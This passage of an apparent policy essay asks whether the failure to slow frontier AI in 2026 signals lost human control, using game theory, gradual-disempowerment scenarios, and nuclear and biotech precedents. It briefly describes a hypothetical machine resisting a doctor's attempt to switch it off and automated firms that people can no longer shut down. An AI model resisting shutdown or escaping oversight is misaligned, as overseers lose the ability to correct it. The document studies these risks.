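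It's also unclear what would count as a solution. Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people really want, which should make them easier to control and more deferential. For example, a machine that is certain its goal is to cut a hospital's costs has a reason to resist a doctor who tries to switch it off, while one that isn't sure people want lower costs can treat the doctor's attempt as a sign that it has made a mistake. If companies could build frontier models this way soon, 6 years might be far too pessimistic, but otherwise it might be optimistic.

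So the failure to slow down doesn't show how much time is left or how much time the problem needs. Someone who thinks there are 10 years left and the problem needs 6 could see every attempt at coordination fail and not worry much. For people who already believe premise 2, the failure removes a possible remedy.

It might remove the remedy only for a while. One chief executive told Russell that governments won't step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards that as the best case, because the alternative is a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. In the example above, after a disaster at the end of the third year, governments would have to cut the speed of AI development by two-thirds almost overnight.

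### Competition moves decisions to machines

A failure to slow down could also be a symptom of competition. If competition stops rivals from slowing AI development, it may also stop them from keeping people in charge of what AI does.

Critch, an AI researcher, explains the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It doesn't matter much who walks in front. If you want to keep one person from reaching the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Critch calls this kind of process robust because it continues despite interference with any one participant, and agent-agnostic because different participants can fill each role. Companies that race each other into lowering their safety standards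 are another example. If one company keeps its standards, it falls behind and the others keep racing.

Critch's main story, the "production web", starts with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it do nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back lose business. Soon, automated firms in construction, utilities and manufacturing are trading mostly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. Their goods are cheap, so it's hard to take the firms to court for harming anyone. By the time people realise that the firms are pursuing something other than human welfare, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down.

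Critch then retells the story twice with the same ending, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries either relax theirs or become irrelevant.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, reduces the production web to four steps. First, AI spreads while it is useful. Second, competition leads people to hand control to it. Third, people fail to agree on "when and how much to slow down". Fourth, the automated companies, which no longer have any commercial reason to look after people, become harmful. A failure to agree on a slowdown was therefore on a published list of steps towards losing control three years before *Pacing the Frontier*. But in the story people fail to stop the automation of the whole economy,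 which is far beyond anything that happened in 2026.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that automated companies could stop serving people because the economy, culture and governments have never served people automatically. People steer these systems on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying to, because the systems can't run without human work. Pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI did their jobs, a government would have much less reason to care what anyone thought. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

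In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of banning smarter-than-human general AI, Aguirre (2025) expects the same forces to make AI the winner of the race. One chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers to make faster and better decisions. The executive gets one too, and its advice is so consistently good that eventually all the executive does is click "yes, go ahead". By then, Aguirre thinks, people will not be able to switch these systems off, just as they cannot switch off oil companies or the internet.

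Put together, the argument is:

1. When AI does a job better or faster than people, organisations that hand the job over beat those that don't.
2. So rivals will keep handing decisions over unless they agree on limits and stick to them.
3. Rivals who can't agree to slow AI development probably can't agree on those limits either.
4. Once organisations no longer need people, people lose the means of making them serve human interests.
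5. So the missing slowdown is an early sign that people will lose control of outcomes.

Premise 3 connects all this to a slowdown. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. A lasting slowdown would remove that assumption, so its absence matters. But a country can limit how it uses AI even if AI development continues. It can require a human judge in every trial whatever China does. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such rules put a country at a disadvantage, and that if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up being the ones where people have the least say. They expect such limits to be stopgaps. That seems right for factories and armies, where a country that falls behind can lose a market or a war, but it's less clear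 that requiring human judges would carry a similar risk.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Suppose a fully automated firm runs on AI that does exactly what its shareholders want. It can be as fast as any other firm, so the shareholders have no competitive reason to give up control. A comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* similarly argues that AI which reliably accepts correction from people would solve the problem.

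Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because the economy as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Obedient AI would probably protect its owners for quite a while, but it would do much less for someone who has no shares and whose work nobody needs any more, unless governments still had a reason to listen to them.

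A test of premise 4 should focus on whether people who give work to AI could take it back, or change how the AI does it, if they wanted to. Counting how many people use AI would be the wrong test. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, and many would say the opposite.

### The same worry before AI

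People were making this argument long before modern AI. The French thinker Jacques Ellul published his best-known book on the subject in 1954, and an English translation, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. Ellul used *la technique* to mean all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have rationally worked out to be efficient. He thought that technique had become autonomous and obeyed its own laws.

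In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) collected dozens of claims like Ellul's and asked what truth there was in them. One came from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who observed that science and industry had made some nations so strong that others had to adopt them too, whatever their own traditions. Heisenberg concluded that the process had gone far beyond human control. The nations he described are in much the same position as Critch's countries with strict rules, which relax those rules or become irrelevant.

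*Reframing Technocracy* quotes a passage in which Winner says the question to ask about a technological society is "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?" Certain conditions may prevail regardless of who holds power, and Critch's processes are one way that could happen. *Technological Determinism*, a set of university notes, attributes to Winner the related idea that people may control individual developments without controlling technological change as a whole. The events of 2026 fit this idea rather well. Washington could hold back a model and OpenAI could shelve one, but frontier AI kept advancing.

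Winner also presents the opposing view of Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, who accepted that men may be captives, "but only of other men". If you believe that weapons have escaped human control, you stop looking for the officials who keep ordering them. At Nuremberg, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed the regime's crimes partly on technology, and Winner doesn't accept the excuse. The stakes for an AI executive are nothing like Speer's, but saying "the race leaves us no choice" still distracts from the people who raise the money and approve the training runs.

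Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation" also makes it harder to use the missing slowdown as evidence. The term, as Mars Hill Audio explains, describes people adjusting their goals to suit the technology they have. A government that asks how schools and courts can adapt to faster AI, and never asks how fast AI should go, might be an example. If so, the government's lack of interest in a slowdown wouldn't show that it was in control. But if a government has lost control when it wants a slowdown and can't get one, and also when it doesn't want one, then no failure to slow down could ever count as a free choice, and what happened in 2026 couldn't be evidence either way.

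There is also historical evidence against Ellul's strong claim. Aguirre lists technologies that governments have limited, including nuclear technology, space weapons and human bioengineering, and thinks governments could limit AI too if they had the political will.

### Markets and languages have no controller either

Nobody decides what coffee costs or how English changes, but few people would say that humanity has lost control of either. If it hasn't, the fact that nobody sets the pace of AI isn't enough to show a loss of control. This is a problem for Krueger's first premise, and for anyone who concludes that we are in trouble simply because nobody is directing AI's development.

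Winner points out that "out of control" is interesting only where we expected control in the first place. People expect their governments to be able to stop a dangerous product, and many people who build AI say it is going too fast. By contrast, nobody expects to control how English changes, and most English speakers aren't asking for it to change more slowly.

People can also intervene when a market goes wrong. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell recall that people then stepped in and reversed the damage. Nobody was directing the market before or after the crash, but people could still intervene when it mattered. That ability may be all the control over AI's pace that anyone needs, and Krueger fears it is disappearing.

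Kulveit and colleagues give a deeper reply, using coffee as their example. You can buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because other people want your work. This is how people steer a market that nobody runs. If they lost their wages, the market would still function, but it would no longer serve them.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because customs and ideas survived only if people passed them on. That may already be changing in small ways. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an unstable, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small, but this bit of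 culture spread partly because machines were good at reproducing it.

So AI could differ importantly from markets and languages, but only once it has replaced much more human work. While most of the economy's income still goes to pay people, they keep most of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. People might also keep that influence afterwards. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. If the institutions people build while their work is needed can last after it no longer is, governments that failed to slow AI in 2026 may have another way to keep control.

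## Are companies and governments unable to slow down, or unwilling?

The failure to slow down suggests that humanity is losing control of AI if the companies and governments in the AI race want to slow down but can't coordinate it. If they would rather keep going, the failure mostly reflects that preference and doesn't show that they are unable to slow down.

### Three games with the same ending

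Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps separate being unable to slow down from being unwilling to. Suppose you and a rival each decide whether to race or slow down, and neither can bind the other. The numbers show how good each outcome is for you, and your rival faces the same ones.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
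| You race, your rival slows | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| You both slow | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| You both race | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| You slow, your rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for you whatever your rival does. If your rival slows, you get 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If your rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each by both slowing. Trust doesn't help, because you would race even if you were certain that your rival would slow.

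A 2-point fine for racing makes slowing down the better choice whatever the other side does. Repeating the game can also help. Suppose your rival slows down until you race once, and then races forever. By racing, you gain 1 point now but lose 2 in every later round, so you gain nothing overall if each round matters to you at least a third as much as the one before. But this fails if a single victory ends the game.

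In the assurance game, you most want both sides to slow down, and you race only because you're afraid of slowing alone. Let *p* be the probability that your rival slows. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* > 1/2. So if you think your rival is more likely than not to slow, you have reason to slow too, even without the threat of a fine.

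The threshold of one half depends on these particular payoffs. If slowing alone would be a disaster for you, worth −6 instead of 0, you need to be more than 7/8 sure that your rival will slow too. Coordination is also harder with more rivals. With five companies and the original payoffs, assuming that a single racer spoils the slowdown, you need better than even odds that all four others will slow. If they decide independently, each has to be about 84 percent likely to do so.

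In Deadlock, both sides are truly unwilling to slow down. They prefer racing to slowing down together, so they would reject a deal even if someone could enforce it perfectly.

All three games end with everyone racing, though in the assurance game this happens when trust is too low. Only the first two involve players who can't get something they want.

### Why the danger matters to the game

Which game the AI companies are in depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the prisoner's dilemma to them.

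The prisoner's dilemma changes if racing by either side makes both lose an expected *L* points, from accidents or worse. They avoid this loss only if both slow. Slowing then has the higher average payoff when *p*, the chance that the rival slows, is greater than 1/*L*. With a loss of 2, the dilemma becomes an assurance game with the same threshold of one half. With a loss of 10, slowing is better if the rival's chance of slowing is above 10 percent.

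The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which two firms decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops, so the outcome depends on trust. If the firms strongly suspect each other of being the type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if they trust each other enough, they will probably stop.

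A bigger danger doesn't always make players hold back, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a large advantage, players may race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. In the simple game, for example, this could happen if you're certain your rival will race, because you then suffer the loss *L* whatever you do, so its size can't affect your choice.

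So people who think the danger is small see companies competing normally, while people who think it's large look at the same race and see companies stuck in it because they're failing to coordinate.

### Racing by cutting safety

Companies can also race by putting less effort into safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in 2016. In their model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins the race, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

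Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and each cares only about winning safely itself. The weaker team can score 0.6 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to limit its safety level to about 0.3, so it wins with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster that neither team wanted.

The main result is that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about capabilities. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and everyone can see them, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance is 50 percent, because neither can calculate exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

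That is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open with each other, but the teams in this model choose once and can't react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. With low risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. With medium risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and with high risk only pacing is. Faster safety research favours pacing. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds.

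AI companies do hide capabilities from each other. Days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The two models together suggest that inspectors should tell rivals whether a company is keeping to its limit, but be more careful about revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough.

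### What the companies say they want

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed and thought it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, take it to mean that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did.

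Those are the preferences of the assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a reason to claim them, since it gains if its rivals slow down. A company's statements alone are therefore not enough to tell which game it is in.

Altman told reporters in the summer that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported. Pachocki went further in September, saying he didn't believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that Amodei was "right". Zuckerberg, as described earlier, opposes a coordinated slowdown.

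None of these executives is offering to stop. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

It's hard to reconcile "undesirable" with what he said in January. Perhaps he was imagining a guarantee that he doesn't think anyone can give, or perhaps he changed his mind. Either way, people who want AI to develop more slowly can count him as a willing partner whom competition is holding back, but people who want a full stop can't.

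His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is much less confident about the safety part. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track for one. Someone with those beliefs should put *L* very high, and so be willing to slow down even if there is only a small chance that others will follow. Many such people keep building, which suggests that they think that chance is close to zero or expect to do more good by staying in the race.

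### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

Bessent says the United States "can't" slow down, and his argument has the form of an assurance game. He thinks *p* is about zero, and that slowing alone would be so bad that the United States would need to be nearly certain China would slow too before it tried. If that is his whole reason, a Chinese slowdown that American inspectors could verify should change his mind.

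Trump's reasons are different. He told reporters that the United States is leading China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he blamed "very negative forces" for stoking fears of things he said won't happen. If he thinks the danger is imaginary, he has no *L* to avoid, and if he thinks one victory settles everything, he expects no later rounds in which a rival could punish cheating. Together, those beliefs make the game at best a prisoner's dilemma, and quite possibly deadlock.

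*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this way of thinking. It accepts that the case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, but argues that the assumed payoffs are wrong because supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks. It also argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race. Bessent treats China's choice as independent of US actions, when it may partly be a response to them.

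China responded to Amodei's September essay by calling the talk of a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance.

Guo's statement doesn't show whether China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms, because Amodei hadn't proposed one. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI, and his plan keeps American export controls on chips. He also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. For Beijing, then, "both slow" would have meant agreeing to stay behind, with fewer chips, at the suggestion of an American company whose own government had rejected the idea. A country could turn that down because it wants to win, or turn it down and still want a slowdown on equal terms. No American government has made an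 equal offer that would show which is true of China.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were not sure. In late September, after the summer's incidents, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

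The Hugging Face intrusion and the executives' warnings seem to have changed opinion very little, though the two polls were worded differently and aren't strictly comparable.

Support for a pause depends on how pollsters describe it. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. It told them that some experts had proposed the idea. Of those asked, 67 percent were in favour, 16 percent against and 17 percent unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans want to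 slow AI development, not stop it. Many people probably see a pause that ends when regulation arrives as a way of slowing down.

None of these questions includes a trade-off. Bessent might reasonably ask how many of the 67 percent would still want a pause if China did not pause. Two other results provide indirect evidence. In a May Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, 6 in 10 Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same about competing with China.

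That is very different from the president's priorities, and 67 percent disapprove of how he handles AI. This isn't enough to conclude that the public wants a slowdown and can't get one, because voters often want something without caring enough to base their vote on it. In the same AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so it isn't obvious whom they could have voted for.

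### Are the companies just looking after themselves?

Many critics don't believe the companies' offers show any wish to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has.

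EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists several ways a slowdown might benefit large AI companies. It could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep out smaller and Chinese competitors. Companies that have spent enormous sums could turn to making profits. If models had stopped improving, companies could also use a safety pause as an excuse.

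The last of these doesn't fit the facts, since models were improving faster than ever when Amodei wrote. The others are more plausible. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, similarly complains that AI companies' lobbying doesn't match their words. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wants someone to check its rivals would normally welcome such a law.

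Anthropic, at least, has a reply. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and it did delay its next model by six weeks with no promise that anyone would follow. The July statement is also hard to explain as one firm's strategy. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that it brought together staff from companies with "many bitter rivalries and disagreements". Many signatories are researchers who don't set company strategy.

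Another, simpler reply is that a company that wants to slow down for selfish reasons still wants to slow down. The players in the assurance game all act out of self-interest. If Anthropic would profit from a slowdown that bound all its rivals, its offer is more believable, because it would have less reason to cheat.

But self-interest does affect which kind of slowdown a company or government will accept. Those in the lead prefer rules that keep everyone where they are, while those behind prefer rules that let them catch up. Meta's and China's opposition fits this pattern. Musk's support fits it less well, since xAI isn't one of the leaders. If each party wants only the version that favours itself, they could all sincerely support a slowdown without ever agreeing on one.

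### Antitrust, inspection and investors

Even if the American companies agreed on how to slow down, antitrust law might stop them. It forbids rivals to agree to compete less, and a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models looks a lot like such an agreement. That is why the second step of Amodei's plan needs help from governments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of competition experts, asked whether AI companies that slow down together for safety need special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, with some guidance from the authorities. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned action. One expert warned that industries have long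 set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

AI companies that agreed to limit how fast they develop AI might be unable to defend the agreement on safety grounds, because the US Supreme Court has already rejected a similar argument. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that as an excuse for suppressing competition.

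In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". That may be too harsh, because the legal risk is real. But antitrust law only blocks private deals between companies. A company can still slow down on its own, and the government can still impose the same limit on everyone. The government also enforces antitrust law, so it could give companies much of the reassurance they need.

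Verification is a harder problem. An agreement in the assurance game works only while each side believes that the other is keeping it. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the labs want neutral, government-backed checks and the same rules for every company at the same time. Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to such checks so far. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent, since they would work inside a company that could offer them several times their pay to join it. He adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as his model, have power only because the law puts them there and backs them with fines. Both points seem right, but they apply to evaluators whom a company invites in. A government could pay evaluators properly and make it illegal for a company to remove them.

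No one has the power to send inspectors into a country without its consent, so China and the United States would each have to agree to let foreigners check their data centres. Even then, good monitoring may not be enough at first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can detect a rival's stop quickly, but not quickly enough, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. More transparency can therefore make an early stop less likely until detection is fast enough.

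Companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market and a third of the country's wealth depend on the belief that AI will succeed. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive who announced that the company would slow down alone would be telling investors to expect rivals to take its customers.

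Investors make it hard for one company to slow down alone, but it's less clear how hard they would fight a rule that slowed the whole industry. Under such a rule, each company could spend less on training without falling behind, which might please some shareholders. Others would lose a lot of money, especially those who had paid for chips and data centres because they expected much better models. A government might fear the market's reaction more than any single company does, since it has to consider the effect on everyone's pensions.

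### Who can't and who won't

Anthropic and OpenAI seem partly unable to slow down, because each can pause its own training but not anyone else's. Their leaders say they want frontier AI development to slow, and they have given something up to show it. But neither company has publicly offered its rivals a specific joint limit, so nobody knows how much of the obstacle is competition and how much is their failure to ask.

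Meta looks unwilling, based on Zuckerberg's account. Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to classify. Hassabis responded favorably to a hypothetical question, and Musk agreed with an essay, but Musk had unveiled xAI soon after signing the 2023 letter.

The US government looks unwilling. It held back finished models in mid-2026, so it can make American companies wait. But Basu summed up its terms to them after the White House accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government hasn't tried to get China to slow down as well, so it is unknown whether it could. Bessent may sincerely believe that it would fail, but his belief is untested, which makes it a poor reason to call the government unable.

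With China there isn't enough to go on. It rejected a proposal that would have left it behind, and it has received no other.

These verdicts are connected. American companies can't coordinate partly because Washington hasn't given them legal protection, trusted inspectors or a common rule. It could provide all three, so most of the companies' inability comes from the administration's unwillingness. A president who wanted a slowdown could remove most of the obstacles to coordination among American companies within a year or so, and would then find out whether China had also been unwilling to slow down.

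## Is it too early to draw the conclusion?

Even a president who wanted a slowdown would need a year or so to arrange one among American companies, and longer with China. Most of the people inside those companies who want the option of a slowdown asked for it only in July 2026. On the too-early reading, no slowdown should be expected within five months of that request, so the lack of one doesn't yet show that coordination has failed.

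People who think it is too early to conclude that humanity is losing control can point out that serious requests for a slowdown are recent and that the tools for carrying one out are missing. They can also point out that past agreements on dangerous technologies usually took years.

### When the clock started

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught people little because the models were too weak. If he is right, the request that matters was made in the summer of 2026.

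Amodei had given a different explanation a few months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says there that people like him "could see clearly where the exponential was going", but to most policymakers AI looked about as important as the latest consumer app. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, and hoped lawmakers would use the evidence to write better rules later.

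These explanations apply to a pause and to detailed regulation, but not to the tools for a slowdown. Researchers could have worked out how one country could count another's AI chips before any model showed deception. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies could have started funding that work then. So the request is recent partly because the people best placed to make it waited three years after signing the statement.

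### Tools that don't exist yet

A verified international slowdown needs a way for each country to check what the others are training, a measure of capability on which to base limits, and somebody with the power to enforce them. The July statement says that such tools are missing. If they are, nobody could have arranged such a slowdown by December, whether or not humanity was losing control.

Some signatories stress that the tools also have to be good. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever writes in comments on *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wants people to build the tools before they need them.

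But missing tools explain only why there has been no careful, verified slowdown. OpenAI didn't need any new tools to stop part of its own training in August. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without inspectors, while their negotiators were still arguing about inspections. It helped that each could detect the other's larger tests from far away, which isn't true of training runs. Pacing is harder than stopping in this respect, because it requires a way to adjust the speed of development.

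### How long earlier restraint took

The history of nuclear testing probably gives the strongest support to the view that it is too early to draw the conclusion. Scientists who worked on the bomb warned in 1945 that it would lead to an arms race, but governments didn't seriously discuss ending tests until 1954. *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), an internal American document, records that on 5 February 1954 a member of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed that the government consider a moratorium on large tests. On 2 April, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested exploring the idea to the president, who ordered a study. On 23 June, Dulles recommended that the United States not agree to a moratorium.

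Less than five months passed between the first proposal to restrain nuclear testing and Washington's refusal, roughly the time between the July 2026 statement and early December. Someone who concluded in the summer of 1954 that nobody would ever restrain testing would have been wrong.

They would have had to wait years to find out, though. Five countries began talks in May 1955 and soon disagreed about inspections. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The testing moratorium began in November 1958 and collapsed in September 1961 because both sides were under pressure to test, according to the National Security Archive (2003). In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water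 and in space, but not underground, where cheating was hardest to detect.

The treaty dealt with fallout but didn't stop anyone from developing new weapons. A similar AI agreement might stop agents from breaking into other people's computers while companies trained more powerful agents as fast as before.

The ozone case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1978, the United States banned most spray cans containing them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

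Biologists moved much faster. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter warning of possible dangers from recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms). The letter also asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, so the warning and the first restraint came on the same day. Scientists worked out safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers the agency funded, but that was much of the field at the time.

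It can be too early to declare success as well as failure, because an agreement can fail after everyone has signed it. Countries banned the use of biological weapons in 1925 but could still make them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments signed a convention against developing or stockpiling the weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. In 1980 many people would have counted the convention as a success. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

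| Case | Warning | First restraint | Binding rule | Years from warning to restraint | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | 1945 | 1958, joint moratorium | 1963, partial test ban | 13 | 18 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978, US spray-can ban | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4 | 13 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1974, voluntary moratorium | 1976, US guidelines | 0 | 2 |
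| Biological weapons | 1925 | 1969, US gives up its programme | 1972, convention, secretly broken | 44 | 47 |
| Frontier AI | 2023 | 2026, companies pause some training | No binding slowdown | 3 | More than 3 so far |

By this measure, frontier AI isn't late, because its first restraint came sooner after the warning than in every other case except recombinant DNA. But that restraint was much weaker, since the companies acted separately and briefly, while the nuclear moratorium covered both rivals and lasted almost three years.

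### Why these cases could mislead

All four earlier cases in the table ended in a rule of some kind, which makes agreement look quicker and more likely than it is. A full ban on nuclear tests, including underground ones, still isn't in force 72 years after Nehru called for a halt in 1954, even though governments opened a treaty for signature in 1996. Nobody can calculate an average lag that includes cases like this, because some of them may never end.

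The length of a delay also depends on the starting date. The biological weapons convention took 47 years if we count from the ban on the weapons' use, but only 4 if we count from 1968, when Britain proposed a separate convention. The delay on AI looks very long if we count from Wiener's fears in the middle of the last century, and very short if we count from the July statement.

A list of agreements also leaves out technologies that people gave up without one. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects such cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Countries considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radioactive "death dust" as a weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas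 thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built and tend to assume that any abandoned project they do hear of could never have worked.

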